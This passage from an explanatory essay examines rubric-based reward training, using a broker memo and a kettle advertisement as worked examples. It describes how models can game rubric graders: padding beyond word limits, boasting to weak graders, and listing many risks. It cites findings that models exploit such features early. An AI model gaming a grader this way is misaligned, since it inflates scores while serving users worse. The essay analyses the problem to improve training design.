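| Finds the contract, covers four subjects | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Misses the contract, covers ten subjects | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0 |

If the criteria scores are added up, training would make the second memo's wording more likely and teach the model to write long lists of risks. Grouping all ten subjects together makes this worse. The other grouping scores the first memo slightly higher, and a developer might choose it if those four subjects and the contract all affect next year's sales. Giving a score of zero works best, but only if the expert knew about the contract when she wrote the rubric.

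A weak grader would add its own errors. It might accept "customer concentration is a risk" as a mention of the contract, the third type of mistake that Mahmoud and colleagues list. Meta's method would be risky here if the expert examples were brokers' reports, because the tuned rubrics might reward the kinds of error that Green and colleagues found in such reports.

There is more reason for optimism about advertising copy. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, ordinary rubric training lowered a general measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine but raised it by 16.0 points in creative and other writing. The full grouping method raised the writing score by 24.3 points. The researchers do not know why writing improved. These scores also came from an AI model, and Meta's results show how strongly such graders can favour AI prose.

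The kettle rubric's 30-word limit discourages padding, but a model could still score higher by breaking it. Going over the limit loses 2 points, and an extra sentence gains 5 if the grader accepts it as a reason to prefer this kettle. Boasting might also raise the score, if a weak grader accepted "the best kettle you'll ever own" as a reason to buy it. Praise is normal in advertisements, so it would probably appear in many high-scoring drafts from the start, and Wang and colleagues found that models exploit such features early.

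Rubric training would probably remove the joke about the mug. Without it, the copy still says what the kettle does, states the price, gives a reason to buy and stays within the limit. The joke can earn points only for sounding like the manufacturer's earlier advertisements, and a grader who thinks it sounds different will take 4 points off. A plain sentence that the grader always accepts would earn more on average, even if customers preferred the joke.
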